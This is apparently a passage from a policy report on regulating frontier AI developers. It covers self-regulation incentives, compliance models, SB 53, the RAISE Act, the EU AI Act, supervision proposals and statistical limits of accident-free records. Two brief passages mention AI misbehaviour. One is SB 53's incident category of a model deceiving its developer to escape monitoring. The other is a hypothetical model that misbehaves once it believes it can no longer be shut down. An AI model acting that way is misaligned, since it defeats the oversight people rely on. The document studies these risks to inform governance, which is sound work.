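That reasoning is mostly about stakes. An unsafe bridge would fail the handbook's test just as an unsafe AI model would, even though engineers can inspect a bridge. So the older advice counts against self-regulation of catastrophic AI risk whether or not the risk is observable. Only the 2023 warning about incentives comes close to the argument from hidden outcomes.

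### How critics apply the argument to frontier AI

Much the same is true of the case that AI governance researchers have made. Schuett and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on self-regulation by frontier developers. Market incentives will probably lead developers to invest too little in safety, especially if they believe that the winner of a race takes everything. Developers also impose harm on other people, possibly more than they could compensate for. And democratic governments ought to have a say in a technology that may transform society. All three reasons would still apply if everyone could see how dangerous each model was.

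Like people who want to leave risk management to developers, Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They still want binding principles and close oversight, because they don't expect developers' interests to match the public's. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former members of OpenAI's board, similarly argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies can't be relied on to govern themselves under the pressure of profit.

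*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* criticizes AI companies for judging themselves by their own standards. This is closer to an argument about visibility, because outsiders then learn only what a company has concluded about itself. They are like buyers of a credence good, who cannot judge its quality even after buying it.

It matters which of these arguments is right because they call for different remedies. Audits and whistleblower protections might be enough to make self-regulation work if developers are careless because nobody can see what they do. But if they are careless because the harm falls on other people, the public could see everything they do and still be unable to stop them. This second problem looks at least as serious for AI, and hidden outcomes make it worse by weakening the few outside pressures that might have offset it.

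### What might keep developers careful anyway

Defenders of self-regulation can reply that the relevant observers are other developers, who may see what the public can't. American nuclear operators, for instance, have their own industry safety institute. AI developers have the expertise to judge one another's tests and security, which many governments lack. To do so, they would need access to unreleased models and internal results, which are among these companies' most valuable secrets. They would also need a penalty that a large developer would fear. And where a harm has no precedent, a rival's experts may be no better at recognizing it than the developer's own.

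Another reply is that the people inside these companies don't need a penalty. Many AI researchers took their jobs partly because they worry about catastrophes, and neither they nor the investors would be safe from an engineered pandemic. Lenox grants that owners of closely held private firms may sometimes sacrifice profit for the public good. Such motives probably best explain why developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them to. But staff who care also need the power to delay a release. Without it, the most worried may resign and leave the company to people who worry less. Fear of catastrophe also restrains a developer less if its leaders believe that a more reckless rival will build the same model anyway.

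Concerned staff can also help by disclosing failures. In the example above, raising the chance of a leak from one in a hundred to one in ten makes the body willing to spend about seven times as much on care. Employees of an AI developer can have this effect only if they can recognize a serious failure and bear the consequences of reporting it.

The reply that relies most on self-interest is that developers share a reputation. One catastrophe could turn the public against all of them and lead governments to shut down even the careful ones, much as other chemical companies lost value after Bhopal. Each developer would then have a reason to care about the others' safety, even though outsiders couldn't tell which developers were careful.

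But a good shared reputation benefits every firm, including those that do nothing for it. Suppose a precaution would cost one developer $100 million and reduce the industry's expected losses by $600 million. If twelve developers would share those losses equally, the one that pays saves itself only $50 million, so it won't take the precaution. A developer that would bear a third of the losses saves itself $200 million, so it should take the precaution even if nobody else does. Lenox likewise finds that a critical number of firms may sustain a collective program while others free ride. Frontier AI is concentrated enough for this to be plausible, but a few large, careful developers can't protect the industry from a careless one. The reply also holds only if executives expect the disaster to happen while they are still in charge, and expect the industry to survive it and suffer from the bad publicity.

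A shared reputation also gives developers a reason to keep quiet about one another. If a developer learns that a rival has narrowly avoided a disaster the public doesn't know about, exposing the rival may subject both of them to public anger and new laws. The developer will therefore speak up only if it thinks silence is more dangerous to itself, perhaps because it expects the next failure to be much worse and the public to learn that it knew.

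## The case for risk management required by law and inspected

Coglianese and Lazer's advice about hidden outcomes concerns what the law should regulate, while the visibility condition concerns who should enforce the rules. A government could therefore accept that it can't measure catastrophic risk, regulate how developers manage that risk instead, and still refuse to let developers police themselves.

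This third position relies on outsiders being able to observe a developer's conduct more easily than its results. Suppose a developer's plan requires it to hold back a model for three months after an alarming test. An inspector who can read the test results can find out whether the developer waited, even though no inspector will ever learn whether waiting prevented a catastrophe. A government can then punish a developer that skipped the delay. This reduces risk only if the plan is good and the punishment is large enough to change what developers do.

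### When a firm plans and when it follows the plan

Coglianese and Lazer built a simple model of when a government needs to threaten punishment. A firm first decides whether to study its risks and write a plan, which costs it Cp. If it plans, it learns what the plan would involve and then decides whether to carry it out. Carrying out the plan is worth M to the firm, and M is negative if the plan costs the firm more than it gains. A firm that doesn't plan faces an expected penalty of P1, and a firm that plans but ignores the plan faces an expected penalty of P2. A $10 million fine that the government would impose one time in ten counts as $1 million.

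| What the firm does | What it gains or loses |
|---|---|
| Doesn't plan | −P1 |
| Plans and carries out the plan | M − Cp |
| Plans and ignores the plan | −P2 − Cp |

The second decision is easiest to analyze first. By then the firm has already spent Cp, so it only compares M with −P2. It carries out the plan if M > −P2, which means it will accept any loss smaller than the penalty.

When the firm makes its first decision, it doesn't yet know M, so it has to use E(M), the amount it expects the second stage to be worth. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million and a 90% chance that it will reveal nothing useful, which makes E(M) $100,000. A firm plans if E(M) − Cp > −P1, so with no penalty this firm would plan only if planning cost less than $100,000.

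Setting both penalties to zero shows what firms would do if the government left them alone. There are four possibilities.

| Scenario | Would the firm plan? | Would it follow the plan? | What the law needs to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| B | No | Yes | Planning |
| C | Yes | No | Implementation |
| D | No | No | Both |

Some of an AI developer's precautions probably belong in scenario A. A developer loses money if someone steals its best model, so it has its own reasons to study its security and fix the weaknesses it finds.

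Scenario B covers precautions that are cheap once found but that nobody would bother to look for. Massachusetts's law on toxic chemicals, which requires only planning, is based on the assumption that many precautions are like this. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects their planning had identified.

In scenario C, the firm learns about the danger for its own reasons but doesn't want to pay for the remedy. A developer might test how well its model understands biology because drug companies will pay for that ability. If the model turns out to be good at designing pathogens too, the developer may prefer to release it anyway.

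Scenario D would include a long search for rare kinds of misuse that no customer cares about, followed by an expensive fix. Coglianese and Lazer think D is probably the most common scenario and put food safety in it.

Only scenario A supports leaving developers alone, and hidden outcomes make that scenario less common. M includes any reward a firm gets from customers, investors and the public for being careful, and they will give little reward for care they can't see. The White House agreement of September 2026, which has no announced means of enforcement, sets both penalties close to zero. It is therefore likely to secure only the precautions that developers would have taken for their own reasons.

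Supporters of voluntary frameworks might reply that a dozen developers have published plans, mostly before any law required them to. This shows that developers find some planning worthwhile, but promising to delay a dangerous model is much easier than actually delaying one.

### What current laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a developer must write and publish a safety framework, then implement and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects its model weights, uses outside assessors and handles the risks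 of using its own models internally. The law lets the developer decide where to set the thresholds and how strong to make the safeguards.

A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths or injuries after a theft of model weights, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

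The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An analysis for the California Legislature confirms that a developer can incur this penalty by failing to follow its own framework. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, requiring large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The final version adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The firm's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating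 Frontier AI Models* notes that the attorney general can sue over reporting failures and false statements. A developer that falsely claimed to follow its framework would therefore risk being sued.

New York will also have something closer to a dedicated regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. Large developers will pay assessments to fund the oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, but the final law dropped the third-party audits in earlier drafts.

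The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to write and follow a framework and to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release. They must report a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show how they have done so.

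| Law | Must developers plan? | Must they follow the plan? | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes | Yes | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | 2 to 15 days under the Code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |

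The state laws may not last in this form. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation, only days before New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. Overriding a state law would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, but the order is a sign that the federal government may try. Both states have also prepared for federal rules on incident reporting. California can let developers meet an equally strict federal standard instead of its own, and the law firm Davis Polk reports that New York's new office will be able to do the same.

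### A costly delay and a small fine

All three laws match scenario D because they require developers both to make plans and to follow them. The size of the penalties determines whether the laws change what developers do.

Suppose a developer's framework requires a three-month delay if a test reveals a certain dangerous ability. The test reveals it, and the delay would cost the developer $300 million. The delay would also reduce the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $1 billion to the public. The delay is worthwhile for society, but for the developer M is −$300 million.

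California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. If delaying a model would cost a developer $300 million, the developer would save $299 million by releasing it, even if it were certain to be caught. A fine this size can sway only a developer that was already within $1 million of choosing to delay. The attorney general might argue that the developer had committed several violations, but matching the cost of the delay would take 300 maximum fines in California and 101 in New York.

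The maximum European fine rises with a company's revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the 3% maximum is $300 million, which would match the cost of the delay only if the developer was certain to receive it. For one with $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion, so a 25% chance of receiving it would match that cost. The European Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This may matter more than the fine, because a company can't treat a withdrawal order as a cost of doing business, as it can a fine. SB 53 gives no agency a comparable power.

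Companies have reasons besides fines to obey the law. A court's finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might drive away customers and staff, and many executives don't like breaking the law even when it is profitable. Small fines may be enough to make developers publish their frameworks, since publishing takes little effort and anyone can check a website. They are much less likely to make a developer delay an important model.

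A developer might not need to break the law to avoid a costly delay. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer in the example could remove the clause that requires a delay and then release the model. It would face public criticism, and it couldn't lie about what it had done, but it would have complied with its framework as amended. Zhu's finding that most revisions to these frameworks weakened or removed a commitment suggests that this is a serious gap in the legal duty to follow them.

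### Why enforcing plans can discourage honest planning

Larger fines for firms that ignore their plans can backfire if the government does nothing else, because they give firms a reason not to find out what a good plan would require. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may then avoid planning that they would otherwise have done voluntarily.

Suppose the same developer hasn't yet run its test, which costs $2 million. It estimates a 10% chance that the test will reveal an improvement worth $50 million to it, and a 10% chance that the test will reveal the dangerous ability and trigger the $300 million delay. Otherwise it will reveal nothing. The law doesn't require the test, but it penalizes a developer that ignores its plan after a bad result.

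| Expected penalty for ignoring the plan | Expected gain from running the test | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | Tests, but releases the model whatever it finds |
| $1 million | $2.9 million | Tests, but releases the model whatever it finds |
| $100 million | −$7 million | Doesn't test |
| More than $300 million | −$27 million | Doesn't test |

The developer ignores the danger it finds if the penalty is small, and a large penalty stops it from running the test that would reveal the danger. A penalty of $100 million is arguably worse than none, because it is large enough to prevent the test but too small to cause a delay if the developer ran the test for some other reason.

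The developer will both run the test and delay the release only if the law also imposes an expected penalty of more than $27 million for not testing. This is the argument for requiring both planning and implementation. The EU's Act requires both fairly directly, since it obliges providers to test their models. California requires a developer to assess its models under a framework that the developer writes itself, so a developer that fears a certain result can choose a less revealing test.

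A developer could also run the test and hide the result. Coglianese and Lazer therefore think a regulator needs to see both the plan and the data behind it. They suggest punishing firms that falsify data, protecting whistleblowers and having someone independent take some of the measurements. SB 53 partly does this by banning materially false statements and protecting employees who report dangers. New York's final law left out whistleblower protections.

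The same problem affects how ambitious a plan is. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report from the US National Academies, warns that firms may set themselves easier goals if they expect harsh punishment for missing them. A regulator that can only check whether a developer follows its own plan will reward vague promises, so someone must also be able to judge the plan itself inadequate.

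### Capable regulators and capable firms

The Transportation Research Board concludes that requiring firms to manage their own risks can be a good approach to rare disasters, but only if the regulator can enforce the rules and motivate firms to comply, and the firms can do what the rules require. If either condition is missing and the government can't create it, the regulator should expect disappointing results.

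Frontier developers partly meet the condition for firms. Small pipeline operators complained that they lacked the skills to analyze risks and often preferred detailed instructions, while large operators tended to prefer flexibility. Frontier developers resemble the large operators because they are rich and employ many people who can design tests and write plans. However, pipeline companies can draw on decades of engineering standards and failure records, and AI developers have nothing comparable for catastrophes.

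Building the regulator is harder, and the best examples come from the North Sea. In 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a Norwegian platform that housed oil workers, capsized and killed 123 people. In 1988 an explosion on the British platform Piper Alpha killed 167. Investigators in both countries questioned the traditional approach of having inspectors check whether each platform obeyed a long list of detailed rules. Both governments decided to make operators analyze their own risks and convince the regulator that they could control them.

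In Britain, an operator must submit a "safety case" for each installation, a document often several hundred pages long that identifies what could cause a major accident and explains how the operator will prevent it. The burden is on the operator to prove to the regulator that the case is adequate. Once the regulator accepts it, the operator is legally bound to do what it promised. The operator must also submit proposed changes to the regulator. A similar rule for AI would close the gap in SB 53 that lets a developer rewrite its own framework. Norway has a similar system, in which operators need the regulator's consent before they start drilling or make certain changes.

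This work required different staff, so both regulators phased out their checklist inspectors in favor of engineers and other specialists. An inspector with a checklist can see whether a platform has enough lifeboats, but it takes an engineer to judge whether an operator has overlooked a way for gas to reach a source of ignition. When the Board studied it, the offshore division of Britain's safety regulator employed about 125 people, including experts on wells, electrical systems, diving and human error. They reviewed about 100 safety cases a year, visited installations in teams for two or three days at a time, and billed operators for their hours. Norway's regulator placed teams of its staff in operators' onshore control rooms.

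In the United States, by contrast, about 120 offshore inspectors had to cover more than 2,000 facilities, so their visits usually lasted only a few hours. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the United States also began requiring offshore operators to have safety management systems, but the offshore regulator found these much harder to assess than compliance with technical rules. It also struggled to recruit engineers because industry paid much better.

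Frontier AI has few developers, which makes it closer to the North Sea in one important respect. In 2015 the British regulator carried out planned inspections of installations run by 47 operators. An AI regulator of the same size could assign about ten people to each of the dozen companies that have published safety frameworks. Coglianese and Lazer say approving plans in advance makes most sense when there are few sites to review and when it is hard to specify beforehand what an acceptable plan looks like, and both are true of frontier AI.

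The evidence that the North Sea approach prevents disasters is suggestive at best. Norway's regulator combines reports of fires, gas leaks and similar events into an index, and by this measure the risk of a major accident fell by about half in a decade. But major accidents are too rare to check the index against, and even if the fall was real, the regulations may not have caused it. Government, industry and union representatives all told the Board that the new approach had reduced the risk. They know the industry well, but they had reasons to praise a system they had helped to build.

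The evidence from pollution is firmer because researchers can measure the results. The Board cites a study by Lori Bennear of more than 30,000 American factories, which found that toxic emissions were about 30% lower in states that required planning than in other states, after allowing for other differences. After six years, however, factories in the planning states no longer showed statistically significant improvements. They may have used up the cheap ways to cut emissions, or planning may have become routine. If the second explanation is right, an AI regulator would have to work to keep developers' risk management from turning into paperwork, and it would have no measure like emissions to show when this was happening.

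### Proposals to supervise AI developers

Several writers want governments to supervise AI developers about as closely as they supervise banks. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as officials' power to obtain private information without first suspecting wrongdoing, combined with discretion over how to respond to it. A bank supervisor can read internal risk assessments, interview employees, review new products and require changes without waiting for the bank to break a specific rule.

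Wills proposes a law that would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. At first the supervisors would mostly collect reports, sit in on meetings and spread good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's license. They could also find out how a company was using its unreleased models, which the public has little chance of learning.

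Requiring risk management by law and inspecting it would address some weaknesses in current laws. A developer couldn't avoid scrutiny by writing a vague framework, because the supervisor could ask for a better one. The size of a fine would matter less if the supervisor could delay the release.

Supervision also focuses on the company, which makes sense if the aim is to regulate how it manages risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A company's testing, reporting and security practices persist from one model to the next, while a rule written for one model may soon be out of date.

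How closely supervisors need to watch a company depends on what they are checking. Coglianese and Lazer point out that an occasional visit is enough to check whether a factory has installed an expensive refrigerator, but that a firm may keep its surfaces clean only while the inspector is there. Some AI precautions are installed equipment, such as secure hardware for storing model weights, while others are daily habits, such as following up on warnings from a monitoring system. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, therefore recommends supervisors who monitor a company all the time and know it in depth, as supervisors do in nuclear power and finance.

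Wills admits that supervision has drawbacks. Officials with wide discretion may use it arbitrarily or block useful products, and companies may find it hard to know what the law requires of them. An agency that holds developers' secrets would also be an attractive target for hackers. A longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, where the goal is important enough to justify the discretion, and where supervision could achieve that goal. The article concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

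Many people doubt that inspection would work, because no government agency knows as much about frontier models as the companies that build them. AI companies can pay several times what a government can, so agencies may struggle to hire and keep the best people. Officials who stay may go easy on the developers they supervise because they hope to work for them one day.

Wills replies that governments can offer other attractions, including public service and the chance to make important decisions. This seems to work to some extent for Britain's AI Security Institute, which has recruited researchers from leading AI companies and tested unreleased models with the developers' cooperation. A government could also charge developers for their supervision, as Britain does with offshore operators and as New York plans to do, and use the money to pay higher salaries. With only a dozen or so companies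 to supervise, it would need perhaps a few hundred experts.

Supervisors can also do their job without being better than developers at building models. They need to be able to tell whether a developer's conclusions follow from its evidence, and they can make the developer explain itself until they are satisfied. This is easier, but still demanding. American food inspectors, for example, could often check whether a plant was following its safety plan but not whether the plan was any good.

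These replies deal fairly well with the shortage of staff, but hiring can't fix the shortage of knowledge. British and Norwegian engineers already understood how gas leaks and explosions happen, so they could recognize a poor safety case. Coglianese and Lazer caution that the conditions that make it hard for a government to set other standards may also make it hard to say what "good management" is. An AI supervisor could hire excellent researchers from every leading company, and they might still disagree about whether a test that found nothing dangerous was a good test.

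## What an accident-free record can show

Simple statistics show that waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would do little to settle experts' disagreements about whether a developer is careful enough. No frontier model has caused a catastrophe so far, and developers can cite this in their favor. A government that passes a safety law will be tempted to make the same argument about its law, but it too could learn little this way.

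### The rule of three

Suppose a developer has the same probability p each year of causing a catastrophe that kills thousands of people. The probability of getting through one year without a catastrophe is 1 − p, and the probability of getting through n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. We should therefore expect a clean record after a decade even from a developer running this risk.

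To find out which risks a clean record rules out, statisticians ask how large p would have to be to make the record surprising. They usually count a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, which means solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

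Ruling out a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 would thus take about 30,000 clean years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the public has had about four years of experience with chatbots of this kind. The approximation is poor for so few years, but by the exact formula, four clean years rule out only a yearly risk above 53%. A clean period of any length can't rule out an average of three accidents per period of that length.

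The rule applies to prompts as well as to years, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same reasoning to work out what developers can learn from a safety test that finds no failures. A model that passes all 520 prompts in a typical test set probably fails on fewer than 0.6% of similar prompts. Such a result is more informative about common failures than rare ones. If a model misbehaves on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, 458 passes without a failure multiply the odds in favor of the lower rate by ten. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, 520 passes multiply those odds by only 1.3. Even 100,000 passes can't double the odds if the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000 and the lower rate is half that.

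These calculations assume the trials are independent, and published results often don't fit that assumption. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' reported failure rates of zero or near zero. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and in a report on Gemini, Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded, so neither number can be used directly in the formula. If a developer doesn't give the number of trials or explain how it rounded, a reported "0%" may include some failures.

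### Telling a careful developer from a careless one

A decade without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a developer is careful. This matters because a government may not need to know the exact risk if it can tell careful developers from careless ones. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless one has a 1 in 100 chance. The careful developer has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the careless one has a 90% chance, so a clean decade is only 1.1 times as likely from the careful developer. It would take about 330 clean years for the evidence to favor carefulness by 20 to 1.

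A catastrophe would be much more informative than a year without one. In any year, it is ten times as likely with a careless developer as with a careful one, so a single catastrophe would cancel out the evidence from about 250 accident-free years.

An observer's conclusion from a clean record should also depend on what the observer believed beforehand. Under Bayes' theorem, the observer multiplies the prior odds that the developer is careful by how many times likelier a clean record is from a careful developer than from a careless one. The table applies this rule to three observers with different prior beliefs.

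| Initial belief that the developer is careful | After 10 clean years | After 100 clean years | After 330 clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 22% | 69% |
| 50% | 52% | 71% | 95% |
| 90% | 91% | 96% | 99% |

After a decade without an accident, the skeptic and the optimist disagree almost as much as they did at the start. Both have reasoned correctly, but the developer's record accounts for very little of what either believes about it.

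A small chance that a system is very unsafe can also account for most of its expected risk. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the unsafe 10%.

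Safe operation quickly reduces this doubt for airliners. After 300 flights without an accident, the passenger's risk falls to about 1 in 18,000, because a bad aircraft model would probably have crashed by then. An airline can fly that many times in a few months. If each trial took a year, the same reassurance would take 300 years.

The developer's own argument for safety has the same problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that safety cases generally make yes-or-no claims, such as that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and recommends stating the probability that the claim is true. Even if a developer is 90% sure of its claim, the 10% chance that it is wrong could account for most of the danger.

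A clean record is still useful. Someone who thought in late 2022 that chatbots had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe each year should have become much less confident after four clean years, which would have had only a 1 in 16 chance of happening if that estimate were right. A short record can refute the most alarming predictions, but it can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, and a sensible policy might tolerate only the smaller one.

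### Software too reliable to test

Engineers faced this problem long before frontier AI. By the early 1990s, computers were taking over the controls of civil aircraft, and American guidance called for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

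Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for this kind of reliability. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, engineers who ran one copy until it failed would wait about 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

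Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough, because the common bugs appear first and the rest get steadily harder to find. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one experimental program and estimated that engineers would need to remove 23 bugs to make it reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem through Bayes' theorem. They imagined an observer with no prior opinion about how often a program fails. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

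t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after 1,000 clean hours, the observer should give the program an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Rushby uses similar reasoning in *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems* to argue that engineers can't guarantee the safety of a neural network by testing or from experience. All the aircraft of one type may fly a billion hours in total, but engineers can test their software for perhaps 100,000. By the formula, software that runs for 100,000 hours without failing has about one chance in 10,000 of lasting the full billion.

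An observer who starts out believing a system is reliable will draw a more favorable conclusion from an accident-free record, but mostly because of that initial belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want to conclude that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and they have tested it for 1,000 hours without a failure. To reach that conclusion, they would have to believe before the test that the chance was 46%, so the test would add only four percentage points.

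Faster computers now let engineers simulate far more hours of operation. Looking back after about twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that this had not removed the difficulty. Once a test is long enough, the main doubt is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that checks the answers is right. They also said that the limit to what engineers can show varies with the system and the evidence available about it.

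Airliners became very safe even though nobody could prove in advance that their software was reliable enough. Aviation authorities certified it based on good engineering practice and documentation. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident in a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The software-related accidents came from mistakes in the requirements themselves, as when Boeing failed to deal with the danger of a single faulty sensor on the 737 MAX.

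Aircraft software is the best precedent for regulating how developers work when nobody can measure the results. But aircraft engineers also had detailed knowledge of how their software worked. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby explain that traditional methods require a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which is lacking for AI. The AI safety frameworks they examined relied on weaker evidence, such as red-teaming.

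### Why the count is worse for AI

The calculations so far treat each clean year as another trial of the same thing. For frontier AI this is too generous.

Developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may have abilities that none of its predecessors had. If earlier models couldn't have helped anyone build a biological weapon, their accident-free record is no evidence about the safety of a model that can. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether engineers could instead trust a method that had always produced good software. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance of failure. This assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity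 between programs. It also assumes that the earlier successes were real, but an AI developer knows only that its earlier models haven't caused a catastrophe, which in some cases may have been luck.

Experience with other disasters doesn't supply the missing evidence. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, note that society has little or no experience with any particular kind of catastrophe, especially one caused by a new technology. The worst catastrophes can also be far larger than the rest, so a past disaster may be a poor guide to how severe the next will be.

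The enormous number of conversations that people have with AI models provides good evidence about harms that a single conversation can cause. It does not fully make up for the short record, because copies of a model share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. If a model would misbehave only once it received evidence that its developer could no longer shut it down, a million copies might all receive that evidence on the same day. A billion earlier conversations without incident would not have tested how the model behaves in that situation.

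A similar problem affects safeguards. If a model fails to refuse one dangerous request in 1,000 and a separate filter misses one in 1,000, only one in a million would get past both, provided the failures were independent. But a cleverly disguised request may fool both. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Butler and Finelli add that engineers could test a set of programs for 100 years, see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the failures were independent, even if joint failures were 1,000 times as common as independence would imply.

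Newer statistical methods can help with some unfamiliar failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a procedure for deciding when to release a system, based on the chance that it will fail in a way testers haven't yet seen. But the procedure relies on independent test inputs, and nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of future terrorists or of situations that have never arisen.

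An accident-free record leaves out harms that have been set in motion but have not yet occurred. If criminals take five years to turn a stolen model into a weapon, a ten-year record covers the consequences of only the first five years of security. A four-year record would provide no evidence about that danger.

At the extreme, a catastrophe could kill everyone who might have recorded it. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this biases estimates of such risks, an effect they called the "anthropic shadow". Anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was high or low. On this view, survival is little or no evidence that the risk was low.

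Critics reply that survival is still evidence. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that the historical record is biased in this way. In a well-known story about a firing squad, fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. He could not have observed any other result, since he would be dead, but it would still be strange for him to conclude that he has learned nothing about whether they meant to kill him. The critics' argument seems stronger, because people are more likely to be around to look back if the risk is low.

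The dispute over whether survival counts as ordinary evidence makes very little difference here. It concerns only catastrophes that would leave no observers, while safety frameworks also cover attacks that kill thousands. Even if survival does count, four accident-free years favor the careful developer in the earlier example by only 1.04 to 1, so ignoring them would hardly change anyone's opinion.

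### Ignorance on both sides

In the spring of 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Many observers had thought American rules on offshore drilling were working well, and a few weeks earlier President Obama had said in a speech that new technology had made drilling significantly safer.

The Transportation Research Board warns that after a long period without a major accident, regulators can wrongly conclude that their rules work, and that a single catastrophe can lead to the opposite mistake. In the earlier example, someone who was 99% sure that a developer was careful should still be about 91% sure after one catastrophe.

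An AI regulator would be in the same position. Suppose a new law halves the yearly risk of a catastrophe, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. It would take about 600 years without a catastrophe to provide 20-to-1 evidence that the law had worked. A developer would need just as long to learn whether its safety framework had halved the risk. The developer can see its own tests and security logs, but it has no more evidence about catastrophes than the government has.

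So a developer can't cite the absence of catastrophes as proof that it should be left alone, and a law's supporters can't credit the law with the quiet years after it passes. Both also have to defend precautions whose costs are visible but whose benefits aren't. This is probably harder for a developer, which loses customers while it delays a release, than for a regulator, which doesn't sell anything. But a legislature can also lose interest in a danger if no catastrophe occurs.

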